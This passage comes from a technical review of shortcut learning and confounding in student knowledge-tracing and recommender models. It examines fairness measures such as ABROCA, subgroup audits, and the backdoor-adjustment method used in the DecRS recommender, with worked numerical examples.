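Even then, some of the network's units kept the shortcut while others specialised in the signal, a division that *Complexity Matters* (2024) had already reported. A model that has stopped making obvious shortcut errors may therefore still contain the shortcut. Deeper networks are harder to divide into signal and shortcut parts. In the vision models studied in *On Measuring Localization of Shortcuts in Deep Networks* (2025), early layers mostly encoded the shortcut and later layers mostly lost the signal, but no single layer was responsible for the reliance on the shortcut.

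How a model is trained also affects how much it relies on shortcuts. Li, Gai and Zhang (2026), in *Deciphering Shortcut Learning from an Evolutionary Game Theory Perspective*, trained networks on coloured handwritten digits and found that they learned the colour quickly and the digit's shape later. Adding random noise to the images increased reliance on colour, while training on smaller batches reduced it.

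The choice of optimiser, the rule for updating a model's weights, has less consistent effects. In *The Rich and the Simple* (2025), models trained with standard gradient descent relied heavily on a simple shortcut, while those trained with the popular optimiser Adam learned more of the signal. *To Use or not to Use Muon* (Dragutinović, Zhang and Ranganath, 2026) compared gradient descent with a newer optimiser, Muon, on images of digits in which the position of one pixel also revealed the label. Gradient descent learns the stronger feature first, while Muon learns both at once. On images without the pixel, gradient descent did better if the pixel had been faint in training, because the digit was then the stronger feature, and Muon did better if it had been bright.

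Adding exceptions to the training data helps, but which exceptions are added also matters. *Mind the Tail* (2026) trained models on selected parts of Waterbirds. Accuracy on the worst group was 52.3% with a random selection and 63.7% with a random selection that had a larger share of exceptions. When the selection kept that larger share but included only the most difficult images, accuracy was 52.2%.

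Large pretrained models also rely on shortcuts. The multimodal language models tested in *SpurLens* (2025) were less accurate on Waterbirds when the usual background was missing, even though they had not been trained on that dataset. *Escaping the SpuriVerse* (2025) found that 15 such models often relied on misleading cues in realistic images. Training them on artificial counterexamples helped with cues they had not seen before but lowered their overall performance. Both studies used models that are now more than a year old.

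### From backgrounds to user records

Some of this should apply to user records, because training uses the same loss and gives common, easily learned patterns the same early advantage. *Shortcut Features as Top Eigenfunctions of NTK* (2026) reports that a network trained on Waterbirds without pretraining also learned that most of the birds were landbirds. This base rate became a second shortcut, much like the usual answer to a question in tutoring. *Rethinking Popularity Bias in Collaborative Filtering via Analytical Vector Decomposition* (2025) derives a comparable effect for recommenders that learn by ranking clicked items above others. Training arranges the item vectors by popularity along a shared direction, so the representations themselves encode popularity.

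Average test results can hide the problem in both settings. Delzer and Bender (2026), in *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans*, note that test images usually contain the same correlation as the training images. They also found that when exceptions are very rare, researchers have too few to choose reliably between models. Testing on held-out students from the same tutoring system presents the same difficulties.

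Most importantly, a student's record never determines the next answer the way a bird's shape determines what kind of bird it is. Puli and colleagues distinguish tasks with a perfect signal from tasks in which the shortcut adds information. In the second kind, the best possible predictor on the training data also uses the shortcut.

In the two-feature example, suppose the signal is right in only 80 of the 100 cases, and its errors are independent of the shortcut's. The two features then disagree in 26 cases, of which the shortcut is right in 18 and the signal in 8. The best model follows the shortcut in all 26, giving the shortcut's answer a score of 18/26 = 0.69. It is wrong about all ten atypical cases, but it already makes full use of the evidence, so longer training would not change its predictions.

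Starvation is also likely to be weaker in tutoring. A shortcut that is right 95% of the time, like the background in Waterbirds, reduces the push on the signal from 0.5 to 2 × 0.95 × 0.05 = 0.095. Predicting the usual answer to each question is right about 67% of the time, which reduces the push only to 0.44. This comparison is crude, and starvation could still be severe on questions that 95% of students get right. But it suggests that knowledge tracing models rely on the question mainly because a few past answers are weak evidence about the next one.

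A model's errors identify atypical users less reliably than atypical images. In *Discovering Latent Groups for Robust Classification*, Garg, Aïvodji and colleagues (2026) calculate that if a model's predictions follow the background in 98% of Waterbirds images, birds on atypical backgrounds make up 72% of its errors, although they are only 5% of the data. In the earlier example of 1,000 students, 900 of whom get 80% of questions right and 100 of whom get 30% right, a model that always predicts that the student will answer correctly makes 250 errors per 1,000 answers. Of these, 70, or 28%, involve the minority. The rest occur when typical students answer incorrectly, so a method that treated every error as a sign of an atypical user would mostly select typical users.

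The rebalanced test also concerns a different shortcut from the one Zhou and colleagues describe. It shows that models rely on a question's success rate among all students, but it doesn't show that they rely too much on a student's own success rate.

*Breaker* (Wang, Feng and colleagues, 2025) gives a more direct example, from the recommender literature, of a shortcut on the user's side. It studies a service on the Chinese platform Meituan that shows each user one promotional item at a time. Some people click on almost anything and others on almost nothing. The model can learn this from its plentiful user data, but it doesn't help the service choose between items for the same person. The most important user feature was six times as important as the most important item feature, and adding the item features reduced log loss by only 0.00005.

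The tiny improvement might also mean that the items were too similar for the choice to matter much, because staff picked them from a limited range. The model's errors about individual preferences would then again come from a lack of evidence.

Finally, a shortcut can come from outside the records. *Inverse Scaling in Test-Time Compute* (2025) asked language models to predict students' grades without giving them any examples. Study hours predicted grades best, with a correlation of 0.73. As the models reasoned for longer, they gave more weight to sleep and stress and less to study hours, and their predictions got worse. The models had not been trained on these students' grades, so the shortcut probably came from general assumptions about what affects grades.

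## Which users get worse predictions

A model that learns mostly from common patterns should do worst for users who don't fit them. Researchers test this by comparing the model's errors across subgroups of users. Some group users by their records, separating low from high performers, or people with steady tastes from people with changing ones. Others group them by personal attributes such as poverty, gender or disability.

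The theory that a historical distribution acts as a confounder is about students' records of past answers. A student from a poor family may have an excellent record, so a gap in prediction accuracy between richer and poorer students is only indirect evidence for the theory. Grouping students by their records is more direct, but it can mislead if the same answers are used to define the groups and measure the errors. Suppose 1,000 students each have a 70% chance of getting any question right, and each answers ten. About 150 of them will get five or fewer right, with an average success rate of 46%. A model that predicted 0.7 for every student was correct, but a researcher who labels these 150 as low performers will conclude that it overestimated them. Researchers can avoid this by defining the subgroups from earlier answers and measuring errors on later ones.

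### Measuring the difference

The most direct check is calibration within a subgroup, which compares the subgroup's average score with its actual success rate. Even a perfect model can fail this check if there is little evidence about each student.

Per-group AUC is AUC computed on one subgroup's answers. AUC depends only on the order of the scores, so the AUC for weak students would stay the same if a model added 0.1 to all their scores. It therefore can't detect the overestimation of weak students that worries Zhou and colleagues.

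Worst-group accuracy is a model's accuracy on the subgroup where it is least accurate. It suits the bird photographs, where a good enough model could get every image right. In tutoring, it partly reflects how predictable the students are. A rule that always predicts the student will answer correctly is 90% accurate for students who get 90% of questions right and 55% accurate for students who get 55% right.

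ABROCA compares two subgroups' ROC curves. To draw such a curve, we lower the cutoff for predicting a correct answer from 1 to 0. At each cutoff, we plot the share of right answers above it (the true positive rate) against the share of wrong answers above it (the false positive rate). The area under the curve is the AUC, and ABROCA is the area between the two subgroups' curves:

ABROCA = ∫ |ROC₁(t) − ROC₂(t)| dt, for false positive rates t from 0 to 1

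The absolute value matters when the curves cross. Suppose two subgroups each gave two right and two wrong answers. Ranked from highest score to lowest, one subgroup's answers were right, wrong, wrong, right, and the other's were wrong, right, right, wrong. Both AUCs are 0.5, so comparing them shows no difference. But the curves are 0.5 apart at every false positive rate, with one higher in the first half and the other higher in the second, so ABROCA is 0.5.

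The absolute value also makes chance differences add up instead of cancelling out. Borchers and Baker (2024), in *ABROCA Distributions For Algorithmic Bias Assessment*, simulated samples of 5,000 answers from subgroups with identical true ROC curves. ABROCA was still above zero, and it was especially high and variable when 90% of the students belonged to one subgroup and 90% of the answers had the same outcome. *Toward Sufficient Statistical Power in Algorithmic Bias Assessment* (2025) reports that these chance values follow no standard distribution, and recommends a randomisation test instead of a formula. In this test, researchers shuffle the subgroup labels many times, recalculate ABROCA each time, and check how often the result is at least as large as the value from the real labels.

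### Training on high success rates and testing on low ones

Zhou and colleagues tested how well models perform on results much weaker or stronger than those in their training data. They split EdNet data into three parts by the share of correct responses: below 60%, 60% to 80%, and 80% or above. They then trained their own model, DisKT, and four others on each part, and tested all of them on the lowest and highest parts.

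Every model had a lower AUC when it was trained on the part of the data with the highest success rates and tested on the part with the lowest, or the reverse. Some rival models fell to about 0.5, which is no better than guessing, while DisKT stayed above 0.6. DisKT's AUC dropped considerably without its causal correction. Zhou and colleagues conclude that the other models overestimate weak students after training on high success rates and underestimate strong students after training on low ones.

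That conclusion depends on what Zhou and colleagues split into three parts. Their appendix describes a random sample of 5,000 students, with 12,117 questions and 676,276 answers, but they don't specify there or in the main text whether the parts contain different students, questions or topics. They describe the highest part as simple questions, and they base the split on classical test theory, which they use elsewhere to calculate the difficulty of topics. Both details suggest that they divided questions or topics.

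The low AUCs are further evidence for this. Cui and colleagues found that a rule using only each question's usual success rate has an AUC of about 0.70 on EdNet. Questions that are hard for strong students are generally hard for weak ones too, so a model trained on strong students should rank weak students' answers much better than chance. An AUC near 0.5 is easier to explain if the model had not been trained on the test questions and so had no information about their difficulty. In that case, the experiment shows that DisKT predicts better on unfamiliar questions, which is useful but is little evidence about its predictions for unusual students.

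A fall in AUC can't show that scores were too high or too low. Zhou and colleagues accept that AUC measures the problem only indirectly, and they add a measure of their own. Using only the wrong predictions, it compares how right answers are distributed across topics with how average scores are distributed. The measure is zero if the two distributions match. DisKT had the best result on it in all three parts.

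This measure has the same flaw as the paper's earlier chart. Suppose a perfect model gives every answer on an easy topic a score of 0.8 and every answer on a hard topic a score of 0.2. Its wrong predictions are the wrong answers on the easy topic and the right answers on the hard one. The right answers it mispredicts are therefore all on the hard topic, which has only a fifth of the total score, so the measure is ln(1/0.2) = 1.61. A much vaguer model with scores of 0.51 and 0.49 gets ln(1/0.49) = 0.71, so it counts as less biased.

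DisKT predicts better than its rivals on EdNet overall, with an AUC of 0.738 compared with 0.705 for the next best model. But a fair test of its predictions for weak students would group students by their early answers, use the same questions for every group, and compare predicted scores with actual success rates.

### Inactive users and changing tastes

Recommenders also serve some users worse than others. In *Causal Distillation for Alleviating Performance Heterogeneity in Recommender Systems*, Zhang, Jiang and colleagues (2024) trained a neural recommender called DIN on Amazon book reviews. They divided the users into groups of equal size, first by how many books they had reviewed and then by how steady their tastes were. To measure steadiness, they sorted the books into 18 levels of popularity and compared the mix in the first and second halves of each user's history. Recommendations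 were less accurate for users who had reviewed fewer books and for users whose mix had changed more.

An inactive user gives the model less to learn from, so some of this gap would exist with any model. To isolate the rest, Zhang and colleagues also trained a separate model for each group. They attribute the gap between these separate models to the data, and any increase under joint training to bias in the model:

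model bias = spread of accuracy under joint training − spread under separate training

Here the spread is the standard deviation across groups. Joint training helped the active and steady users most, so the difference was positive.

The formula can produce a positive result when nobody is worse off. Suppose separate models score 0.60 for active users and 0.50 for inactive ones, and a joint model scores 0.66 and 0.52. The spread rises from 0.071 to 0.099, so the formula gives a model bias of 0.028, although both groups get better recommendations. The measure also varies greatly between models. Averaged over five measures of accuracy and presumably in percentage points, the results were:

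| Recommender | MovieLens | Amazon books | Alipay |
|---|---|---|---|
| DIN | 0.73 | 2.46 | 2.34 |
| DeepFM | 7.18 | 0.22 | 2.00 |

DeepFM has about ten times as much bias as DIN on MovieLens, but less than a tenth as much on Amazon. If the bias came mainly from confounding in users' behaviour, the results for the two models should be more alike.

Zhang and colleagues train a single model both to predict clicks and to imitate the group models. With DIN on MovieLens, this reduced the measured gap from 0.73 to 0.11. The item a user chose next ranked among the top five of 101 candidates 35.6% of the time, up from 31.0%. Most of the improvement went to inactive users and those with changing tastes, while a few groups of active users did slightly worse. Another correction, which gives cases different weights, narrowed the gap on MovieLens to 0.31 but lowered the overall AUC from 0.819 to 0.803.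 Zhang and colleagues suspect that it narrowed the gap by making predictions worse for active users. The gap can therefore shrink because some users get better recommendations or because others get worse ones.

None of this isolates people with niche tastes, because someone who has always read obscure books counts as steady in this study. The test may also favour mainstream users, because the other 100 candidates are random items that the user has not chosen. Most items in a large catalogue are unpopular, so a model can often pick out a bestseller by its popularity alone, but this won't help it find the obscure book that a niche reader chose. The simulations by Chaney and colleagues are more direct evidence about niche users, although they involve no real people. In them, the users who benefited least seemed to be those whose tastes the model represented poorly.

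### Poorer students and a more accurate model

The most thorough comparison of students by personal attributes is *Accuracy Is Not Enough* (Dang, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026), which tested four neural knowledge tracing models on two datasets. Eedi contains 15.9 million answers to multiple-choice mathematics questions by 118,971 students. OULAD contains 166,875 marks for work submitted by 19,822 students at the Open University, a British distance-learning university.

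In the Eedi data, eligibility for free school meals or extra school funding serves as a sign of poverty. The data include this information for only 29% of students. The test data included 1,702 eligible students, who got 52.9% of questions right, and 5,085 others, who got 60.0% right.

| Model | AUC, all students | AUC gap for poorer students | ABROCA |
|---|---|---|---|
| DKT (the model of Piech and colleagues) | 0.765 | −0.018 | 0.018 |
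| DKVMN | 0.757 | −0.018 | 0.018 |
| SAKT | 0.757 | −0.018 | 0.018 |
| AKT | 0.807 | −0.023 | 0.023 |

ABROCA matches the AUC gap for every model, so the ROC curve for poorer students lies below the curve for other students almost everywhere. The gap is small but unlikely to be due to chance, since none of 200 random shuffles of the labels gave a value as large. There is little or no gap between boys and girls, with an ABROCA of 0.004 or less.

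AKT is the most accurate model and has the largest gap. It learns a difficulty for each of the 27,613 questions, while the other models use only the topics. When Dang and colleagues removed these difficulties and left everything else unchanged, AKT's AUC fell to 0.766 and its ABROCA to 0.018, about the same as the other models. The question difficulties therefore account for both AKT's higher accuracy and its larger gap.

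Disadvantaged students probably get better predictions from AKT than from the other models, although Dang and colleagues conclude that the extra accuracy comes partly to their detriment. Overall AUC rose by about four points, while the gap widened by only half a point, so poorer students seem to have gained less than others rather than been harmed. A school that went back to a less accurate model to narrow the gap would probably make predictions worse for both groups.

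The gap also varies between topics. Among 195 topics with enough data, the median ABROCA for AKT was 0.029 and the highest was 0.122. Shuffling the labels within a topic still gave a median of 0.018, so most of the 0.029 is chance. After correction for the number of tests, 39 topics had a significant gap. Dang and colleagues consider 39 an upper limit, because the test treated answers by the same student as independent.

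### How the pass mark changes the result

Dang and colleagues counted Open University coursework as successful if it scored at least 70 out of 100, which about 70% of submissions do. The official pass mark is 40, but about 96% of submissions reach it, which leaves few failures to study. With the threshold at 70, predictions were worse for women than for men, with an ABROCA of 0.015 to 0.019. The researchers ran 44 tests across the two datasets, and about two of these would be significant at the 5% level by chance alone. After they corrected for this, the gender gap remained significant in three of the four models. They found no significant gap for students from deprived areas.

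With a pass mark of 60, the gender gap was 0.007 to 0.014 and no longer significant. With a pass mark of 40, it rose to between 0.032 and 0.039. The gap for deprived areas rose to the same range at 40, from 0.005 or less at 70. The gaps at 40 were significant before correction for multiple tests, but not after.

The marks and students were the same each time, so a researcher who tried only one threshold could have reported a gender gap, no gap, or gaps in both gender and deprivation. The results differ partly because predicting who will fail is a different task from predicting who will get 70. Chance also plays a part, because each student in the test data had only seven or eight marks, and at a threshold of 40 there were only about 1,100 failures among 29,000 submissions.

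### Two attempts to close the gap

Dang and colleagues then tried two standard remedies. Reweighting multiplies each case's loss by a weight that makes success equally common in every subgroup:

weight = P(subgroup) × P(outcome) / P(subgroup and outcome)

The success rates in the Eedi test data give weights of about 1.11 for poorer students' right answers and 0.88 for their wrong ones, compared with 0.97 and 1.04 for other students. Weights so close to 1 could hardly change what the models learn, and ABROCA stayed the same to three decimal places.

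The other remedy was adversarial training. A second network is trained to predict the student's subgroup from the user representation, while the main model is trained to make that prediction harder. With adversarial training at full strength, the second network did no better than guessing from the subgroups' sizes, but the gaps stayed almost the same. The one exception was AKT on OULAD, where the gender ABROCA fell from 0.019 to 0.004, a reduction that could have been due to chance, while the AUC fell from 0.839 to 0.711. Dang and colleagues also tried lower strengths of 0.1 and 0.3 on OULAD, which made no clear difference.

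If the models predicted poorer students badly because they used information about the subgroup, hiding that information through adversarial training should have helped, but it didn't. The second network might have missed some of the information, but at low strength it did learn to predict gender from two of the models, so it could find information of this kind. The gap therefore more likely comes from the students' answers, or from how well the data cover them.

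### Smaller gaps in an older model

Studies of Bayesian Knowledge Tracing have found smaller differences. Zambrano, Zhang and Baker (2024), in *Investigating Algorithmic Bias on Bayesian Knowledge Tracing and Carelessness Detectors*, examined 5,856 students who used MATHia, a mathematics tutor, in one district in the northeastern United States. Bayesian Knowledge Tracing had an AUC of 0.782 overall, 0.783 for economically disadvantaged students and 0.779 for the rest. The AUC was 0.790 for English learners and 0.780 for other students. Among combinations of attributes with at least ten students, such as Hispanic students with special needs, the highest and lowest AUCs differed by 0.033.

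Zambrano and colleagues suggest several reasons. They had a lot of data, averaging 1,425 problem steps per student, and the students shared a school district. The company behind MATHia has also spent over two decades adjusting its exercises so that the model fits them better. Another likely reason is that 72% of these students were economically disadvantaged, compared with 25% of the Eedi test students whose status was known. A model that fits the average student in this group would therefore suit disadvantaged students.

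A model can have equal AUCs across groups and still give scores that are too high or too low. In *Fairness of Bayesian Knowledge Tracing for Math Learners of Different Reading Ability*, Stinar, Lee and colleagues (2025) studied 8,549 MATHia students over two school years. They inferred reading ability from students' answers, attempts and hint requests in an introductory exercise, and compared the weakest quarter of readers with everyone else.

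| | Actual success rate | Average prediction |
|---|---|---|
| Weaker readers, 2021–22 | 68.7% | 70.8% |
| Other students, 2021–22 | 77.6% | 75.2% |
| Weaker readers, 2022–23 | 67.3% | 67.9% |
| Other students, 2022–23 | 74.8% | 73.3% |

In both years, the model overestimated weaker readers and underestimated the others. The errors were typically about the same size in both groups, so a measure that ignored their direction would not have shown this pattern.

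The gap varied more between individual skills. The model's predictions were lower for weaker readers in 36 of the 50 skills, by 26 percentage points for applying exponents but only one point for geometric transformations. Stinar and colleagues call this bias, but their measure compares the two groups' predictions with each other, not with how the students actually performed. If weaker readers really do much worse on exponents, a large gap in predictions is correct. Reweighting had almost no effect on these gaps, and the one for exponents went from 26.2 to 26.3 percentage points.

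### Confounding, thin evidence or noisier answers

Stinar and colleagues found errors in the direction that Zhou and colleagues describe, with predictions too high for weaker students and too low for stronger ones. But Zhou and colleagues' explanation can't apply to Bayesian Knowledge Tracing, because the model has no user representation that training could tie to a student's success rates across topics. For each skill, it starts every student at the same probability of mastery and ignores how the student did on other skills.

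A simpler explanation is that the model has little evidence about a student who is starting a new skill. It gives weak and strong readers the same starting score, and the scores separate only as students answer questions. In 2021–22, predictions for the two groups differed by 4.4 points and their results by 8.9, so the model captured about half of the real difference. Stinar and colleagues suggest adding reading as a separate skill on the steps that require it. The model would then use more of the information in the student's record, whereas a correction for confounding would make it rely less on the student's own history.

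The gap on Eedi is harder to explain this way. Poorer students had somewhat shorter records, averaging 148 answers compared with 180, but 148 is still a lot. There were far fewer students under 13 than aged 16 or over, and they had fewer answers each (128 compared with 146), yet AKT's AUC was 1.7 points higher for the younger group. Short records and small subgroups therefore don't always lead to worse predictions.

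Noisier answers could produce the same gap even if the model gave every answer its true probability of being right. Suppose half of one group's answers have a 90% chance of being right and the other half have a 30% chance. The model's AUC for that group is 0.81. In another group the chances are 88% and 32%, perhaps because these students slip more often on questions they can do and guess better on the ones they can't. The AUC there is 0.79. Both groups get 60% of answers right, but the gap in AUC is about as large as the one on Eedi. Students can guess on multiple-choice questions, and those who know fewer of the answers have more reason to. Dang and colleagues also suspect noise, along with poor coverage of some students, but they did not test either explanation.

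Noise could also help explain why using question difficulties widened the gap. A question's difficulty is less useful for predicting answers that depend more on luck. Alternatively, AKT may learn difficulties that fit better-off students, who gave most of the answers. To tell these explanations apart, researchers could estimate the difficulties from poorer students' answers alone and see whether predictions for those students improve.

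Confounding by past success remains possible, but none of these audits tested for it. To do so, researchers would have to group students by their earlier success rates, then compare how students with the same score from the model do on later questions. If students with weak and strong records all score 0.7, but those with weak records then get 60% right and those with strong records get 80%, the model gives past success too little weight. If those with weak records do better instead, the model gives past success too much weight, and only then would reducing its influence make the predictions more accurate.

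## Averaging over the confounder with backdoor adjustment

Backdoor adjustment is one possible remedy when a model gives past success too much weight. It replaces the user's own historical distribution with an average over everyone's. Wang and colleagues built a recommender that uses this adjustment, and it beat the standard models they compared it with, though it is less clear that the adjustment caused the improvement.

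### Deriving the formula

Let U be the presumed cause, Y the outcome and D the confounder. The probability of Y among cases with U = u is an average over the values of D:

P(Y | u) = Σ_d P(Y | u, d) × P(d | u)

The confounding comes from the weights P(d | u), because users with different values of U have different mixes of D. If somebody sets U from outside, the arrow from D to U disappears and U no longer carries any information about D, so the weights become P(d). The other factor stays the same. Among users with the same D, it makes no difference to Y whether U took its value naturally or somebody set it. This gives the adjustment formula:

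P(Y | do(u)) = Σ_d P(Y | u, d) × P(d)

A backdoor path is a path between the cause and the outcome that starts with an arrow into the cause, such as U ← D → Y. For the formula to hold, U must not affect D, and D must block every backdoor path (Xu, Tan and colleagues, 2021, *Deconfounded Causal Collaborative Filtering*).

For a numerical example, suppose that half of all students have a strong past record (D is high) and half have a weak one (D is low). To keep things simple, the user representation is a single digit, which is 1 for 90% of the students with strong records and for 10% of those with weak ones. The chance of answering the next question correctly is

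| | D high | D low |
|---|---|---|
| U = 1 | 0.8 | 0.4 |
| U = 0 | 0.7 | 0.3 |

Of the students with U = 1, 90% have strong records, so the raw scores are

- U = 1: 0.9 × 0.8 + 0.1 × 0.4 = 0.76
- U = 0: 0.1 × 0.7 + 0.9 × 0.3 = 0.34

The adjusted scores give both kinds of record a weight of one half:

- U = 1: 0.5 × 0.8 + 0.5 × 0.4 = 0.60
- U = 0: 0.5 × 0.7 + 0.5 × 0.3 = 0.50

The raw gap is 0.42 and the adjusted gap is 0.10. The adjusted gap is the correct effect of U, since U = 1 adds 0.10 to the success rate whether a student's record is strong or weak. The remaining 0.32 of the raw gap is due to D.

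### A causal effect is not a forecast

The adjusted scores are worse predictions for most of these students:

| Student | Share of students | True success rate | Raw score | Adjusted score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| U = 1, D high | 45% | 0.80 | 0.76 | 0.60 |
| U = 1, D low | 5% | 0.40 | 0.76 | 0.60 |
| U = 0, D high | 5% | 0.70 | 0.34 | 0.50 |
| U = 0, D low | 45% | 0.30 | 0.34 | 0.50 |

The adjustment reduces the error from 0.36 to 0.20 for an atypical student with U = 1 and a weak record, but raises it from 0.04 to 0.20 for a typical student with U = 1 and a strong record. Nine in ten students are typical, so the average error rises from 0.07 to 0.20.

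The formula correctly gives how often students would succeed if everyone had U = 1, but a tutor wants to know how often this student will succeed. The best estimate of that is P(Y | u, d), which is 0.40 for the atypical student and 0.80 for the typical one. A service that knows enough about D to average over it normally also knows each user's own D, so it can use that value instead.

Adjustment can still improve predictions if the model won't know D for new cases and the link between U and D may change. Suppose that in a new school, a share q of students are typical, instead of 90%. The average squared error of the raw scores is

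0.0016 × q + 0.1296 × (1 − q)

while that of the adjusted scores is always 0.04. The adjusted scores are better if q is below 0.7.

Researchers have used the formula in this way to classify texts. *Controlling for Unobserved Confounds in Classification Using Correlational Constraints* (2017) builds on work by Landeiro and Culotta, who adjusted for a confounder so that a classifier would keep working if the confounder's relation to the label changed. In the paper's example, gender and location are correlated in the training data, and the classifier should ignore that correlation. The paper also covers cases where a second classifier has to predict the confounder.

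Ding, Sheng and colleagues (2023) measured the benefits and drawbacks of such an adjustment in *Backdoor Adjustment of Confounding by Provenance for Robust Text Classification*. They trained classifiers to find mentions of drug abuse in medical notes from two sources, a university pain clinic and a database of intensive care patients. In the training data, 50% of the clinic's notes and 20% of the intensive care notes contained such a mention, so an ordinary classifier could treat wording typical of the clinic as a sign of drug abuse. The adjusted classifier learned from the text and the source together. For each new note, it made one prediction per source and averaged them, weighting each by its source's share of the training data.

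Ding and colleagues then varied each source's share of the mentions in the test data. They measured performance by the area under the precision-recall curve, where 1 is perfect. When the clinic's share was even larger than in training, the ordinary classifier scored 0.01 to 0.02 higher than the adjusted one. When the pattern was strongly reversed, the adjusted classifier scored higher, by 0.02 to 0.04 with a list of words as input and by 0.04 to 0.06 with a vector from a language model.

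This was possible because the classifier did not need a new note's source, and because similar wording appeared in notes from both sources, which let the model learn the effects of wording and source separately. A recommender that adjusts for a user's history meets neither condition.

### From the formula to a recommender

Wang and colleagues call their method DecRS, short for Deconfounded Recommender System. For a user representation u and an item i, their version of the formula is

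P(Y | do(u), i) = Σ_d P(d) × P(Y | u, i, M(d, u))

where M(d, u) is the vector for how much the user likes each genre. Calculating this sum requires a list of possible histories, and Wang and colleagues take the histories of all users in the training data. They weight each history by the user's number of clicks, so a user with 200 clicks counts ten times as much as one with 20.

Scoring every film under thousands of histories would be too slow. DecRS therefore averages the histories first and calculates the score only once:

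Σ_d P(d) × f(u, i, M(d, u)) ≈ f(u, i, M(d̄, u)), where d̄ = Σ_d P(d) × d

Here f is the recommender's scoring function. The two sides are equal if the score is a linear function of the history, but most recommenders are not linear. The difference between the two sides is called the Jensen gap.

Suppose there are two equally common histories. Before squeezing, film A has a total of 3 under one history and −1 under the other, while film B has a total of 0.8 under both. After squeezing, film A's scores are 0.95 and 0.27, which average 0.61, and film B's score is 0.69, so film B should rank first. If we instead average the totals before squeezing, film A's total is 1 and its score is 0.73, which puts it ahead of film B. The approximation can therefore change the ranking as well as the scores.

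Wang and colleagues cite a mathematical bound on this error and argue that it is small, especially if most histories are close to the average. For instance, with totals of 1.5 and 0.5 for film A, the error would be only 0.01. But people's tastes in films and books differ a lot, which is why services personalise their recommendations.

To calculate M(d̄, u), the model learns a new vector for each genre. It adds these vectors, weighted by the average history, and multiplies the result by the user's vector, entry by entry. A second version, which Wang and colleagues use for their main results, also includes products of user features with each other and of genres with each other. The recommender then treats M as one more user feature.

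Finally, DecRS blends its score with that of an ordinary recommender, trained separately:

final score = (1 − w) × ordinary score + w × DecRS score

The weight w depends on how much the user's tastes have changed. For each genre, let p be its share in the first half of the user's history and q its share in the second half. The measure of change, a symmetric Kullback–Leibler divergence, is

η = Σ (p − q) × ln(p / q), summed over the genres

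With two genres, a user who moves from 90% action films to 50% has η = 0.88, and one who moves from 95% to 10% has η = 4.4. Wang and colleagues rescale η to run from 0 for the steadiest user to 1 for the most changeable, then raise it to a power α to get the weight w. The best values of α were between 0.2 and 0.4. With α = 0.3, the DecRS score gets a weight of 0.50 even for a fairly steady user whose rescaled η is 0.1.

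### Results on films and books

Wang and colleagues tested DecRS on MovieLens and Amazon book ratings, training on earlier ratings and testing on later ones. They added it to a factorization machine (FM) and a neural version (NFM). Recall@20 is the share of the items a user later rated highly that appear in the recommender's top 20.

| | Ordinary recommender | With DecRS | Relative gain |
|---|---|---|---|
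| MovieLens, FM, all users | 0.1162 | 0.1231 | 5.9% |
| MovieLens, FM, most changeable users | 0.1454 | 0.1768 | 21.6% |
| MovieLens, NFM, all users | 0.1135 | 0.1218 | 7.3% |
| MovieLens, NFM, most changeable users | 0.1442 | 0.1775 | 23.1% |
| Amazon-Book, FM, all users | 0.0370 | 0.0405 | 9.5% |
| Amazon-Book, FM, most changeable users | 0.0659 | 0.0793 | 20.3% |
| Amazon-Book, NFM, all users | 0.0389 | 0.0413 | 6.2% |
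| Amazon-Book, NFM, most changeable users | 0.0709 | 0.0795 | 12.1% |

The larger gains for the most changeable users, those with η above 4, fit the theory that a model does badly when it relies on a history that no longer applies. But the gains don't rise smoothly with η. For FM on MovieLens, they are 14.9% for users with η above 2, 10.8% above 3 and 21.6% above 4, which suggests that the most extreme groups are small.

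These users may also have short records rather than changing tastes. A user with 20 films has at most ten in each half, so the mix of 18 genres can differ greatly between the halves by chance. The ordinary recommenders' Recall@20 is higher for the changeable users than for users as a whole, which fits this explanation. It should be lower if changing tastes made these users hard to predict. But users with short records have fewer films for the recommender to find, so a list of 20 can more easily include a large share of them. DecRS may therefore help users about whom the model has little data, which would be useful but wouldn't show that it helps users whose tastes change.

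The alternatives did less well than backdoor adjustment. Removing genre from the film features raised FM's Recall@20 on MovieLens from 0.1162 to 0.1179. Steck's method, which rebalances the final list, lowered it from 0.1162 to 0.1149. Propensity weighting, which gives cases different weights in training, reached 0.1188 on MovieLens but did not improve results on Amazon.

Xu and colleagues later tested DecRS independently, as a competitor to their own method. They compared DecRS with matrix factorization, a standard recommender that uses only the identities of users and items. The figures are nDCG@5, which measures how many of the top five recommendations the user liked, with more credit for those near the top.

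| | Ordinary test: standard | Ordinary test: DecRS | Rebalanced test: standard | Rebalanced test: DecRS |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon electronics | 0.146 | 0.159 | 0.020 | 0.069 |
| Amazon CDs and vinyl | 0.289 | 0.309 | 0.157 | 0.205 |
| Yelp | 0.298 | 0.306 | 0.101 | 0.111 |

The rebalanced test contains far fewer popular items than the training data. DecRS more than tripled the standard model's result on electronics in this test, but its gains on the ordinary test were modest. Part of DecRS's advantage may come from the item categories it needs, which matrix factorization doesn't use, rather than from causal adjustment. On simulated data with hidden confounders unrelated to categories, DecRS improved the result only from 0.120 to 0.122.

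### One average for everyone

These gains are hard to attribute to backdoor adjustment, mainly because the average history d̄ is the same for every user. Wang and colleagues weight each history by its number of clicks, so d̄ is each genre's share of all clicks in the training data.

In the simpler version of M, the average history affects the result only through the weighted sum of the genre vectors. That sum is a single vector, c, which is the same for every user, so M is just the user's own vector with each entry multiplied by the matching entry of c. For example, if c is (0.5, 2.0), a user with the vector (0.8, −0.4) gets an M of (0.4, −0.8). M adds no information about anybody's history, and the user's vector still reflects their own clicks, as it does in an ordinary recommender.

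Wang and colleagues also use d̄ throughout training and fit the model to the recorded clicks with the usual loss. Because d̄ never changes, it can't help the model tell users apart, and the best score for a given user and item is still the ordinary P(Y | u, i). In the example of strong and weak students, a model given U and a constant would learn the raw scores of 0.76 and 0.34 rather than the adjusted scores of 0.60 and 0.50.

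To carry out the adjustment, a model would have to take each user's own D as an input during training, learn how the outcome depends on it, and then average over other values. Wang and colleagues argue that DecRS handles changing tastes because it was trained on many values of D. This would be true of a model trained with the full formula, but a model trained with d̄ is trained on only one value.

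The improvement may instead come from the added parameters and the new way of combining features. On MovieLens, Recall@20 was 0.1162 for the plain factorization machine, 0.1205 with the simpler version of M, and 0.1231 with the full version. So rescaling the user's vector, presumably together with the blending, was enough for about 60% of the gain. Blending could also help by itself, because averaging two separately trained models often improves predictions. But blending can't be the whole explanation, because DecRS still beat the ordinary recommenders without it, though by less.

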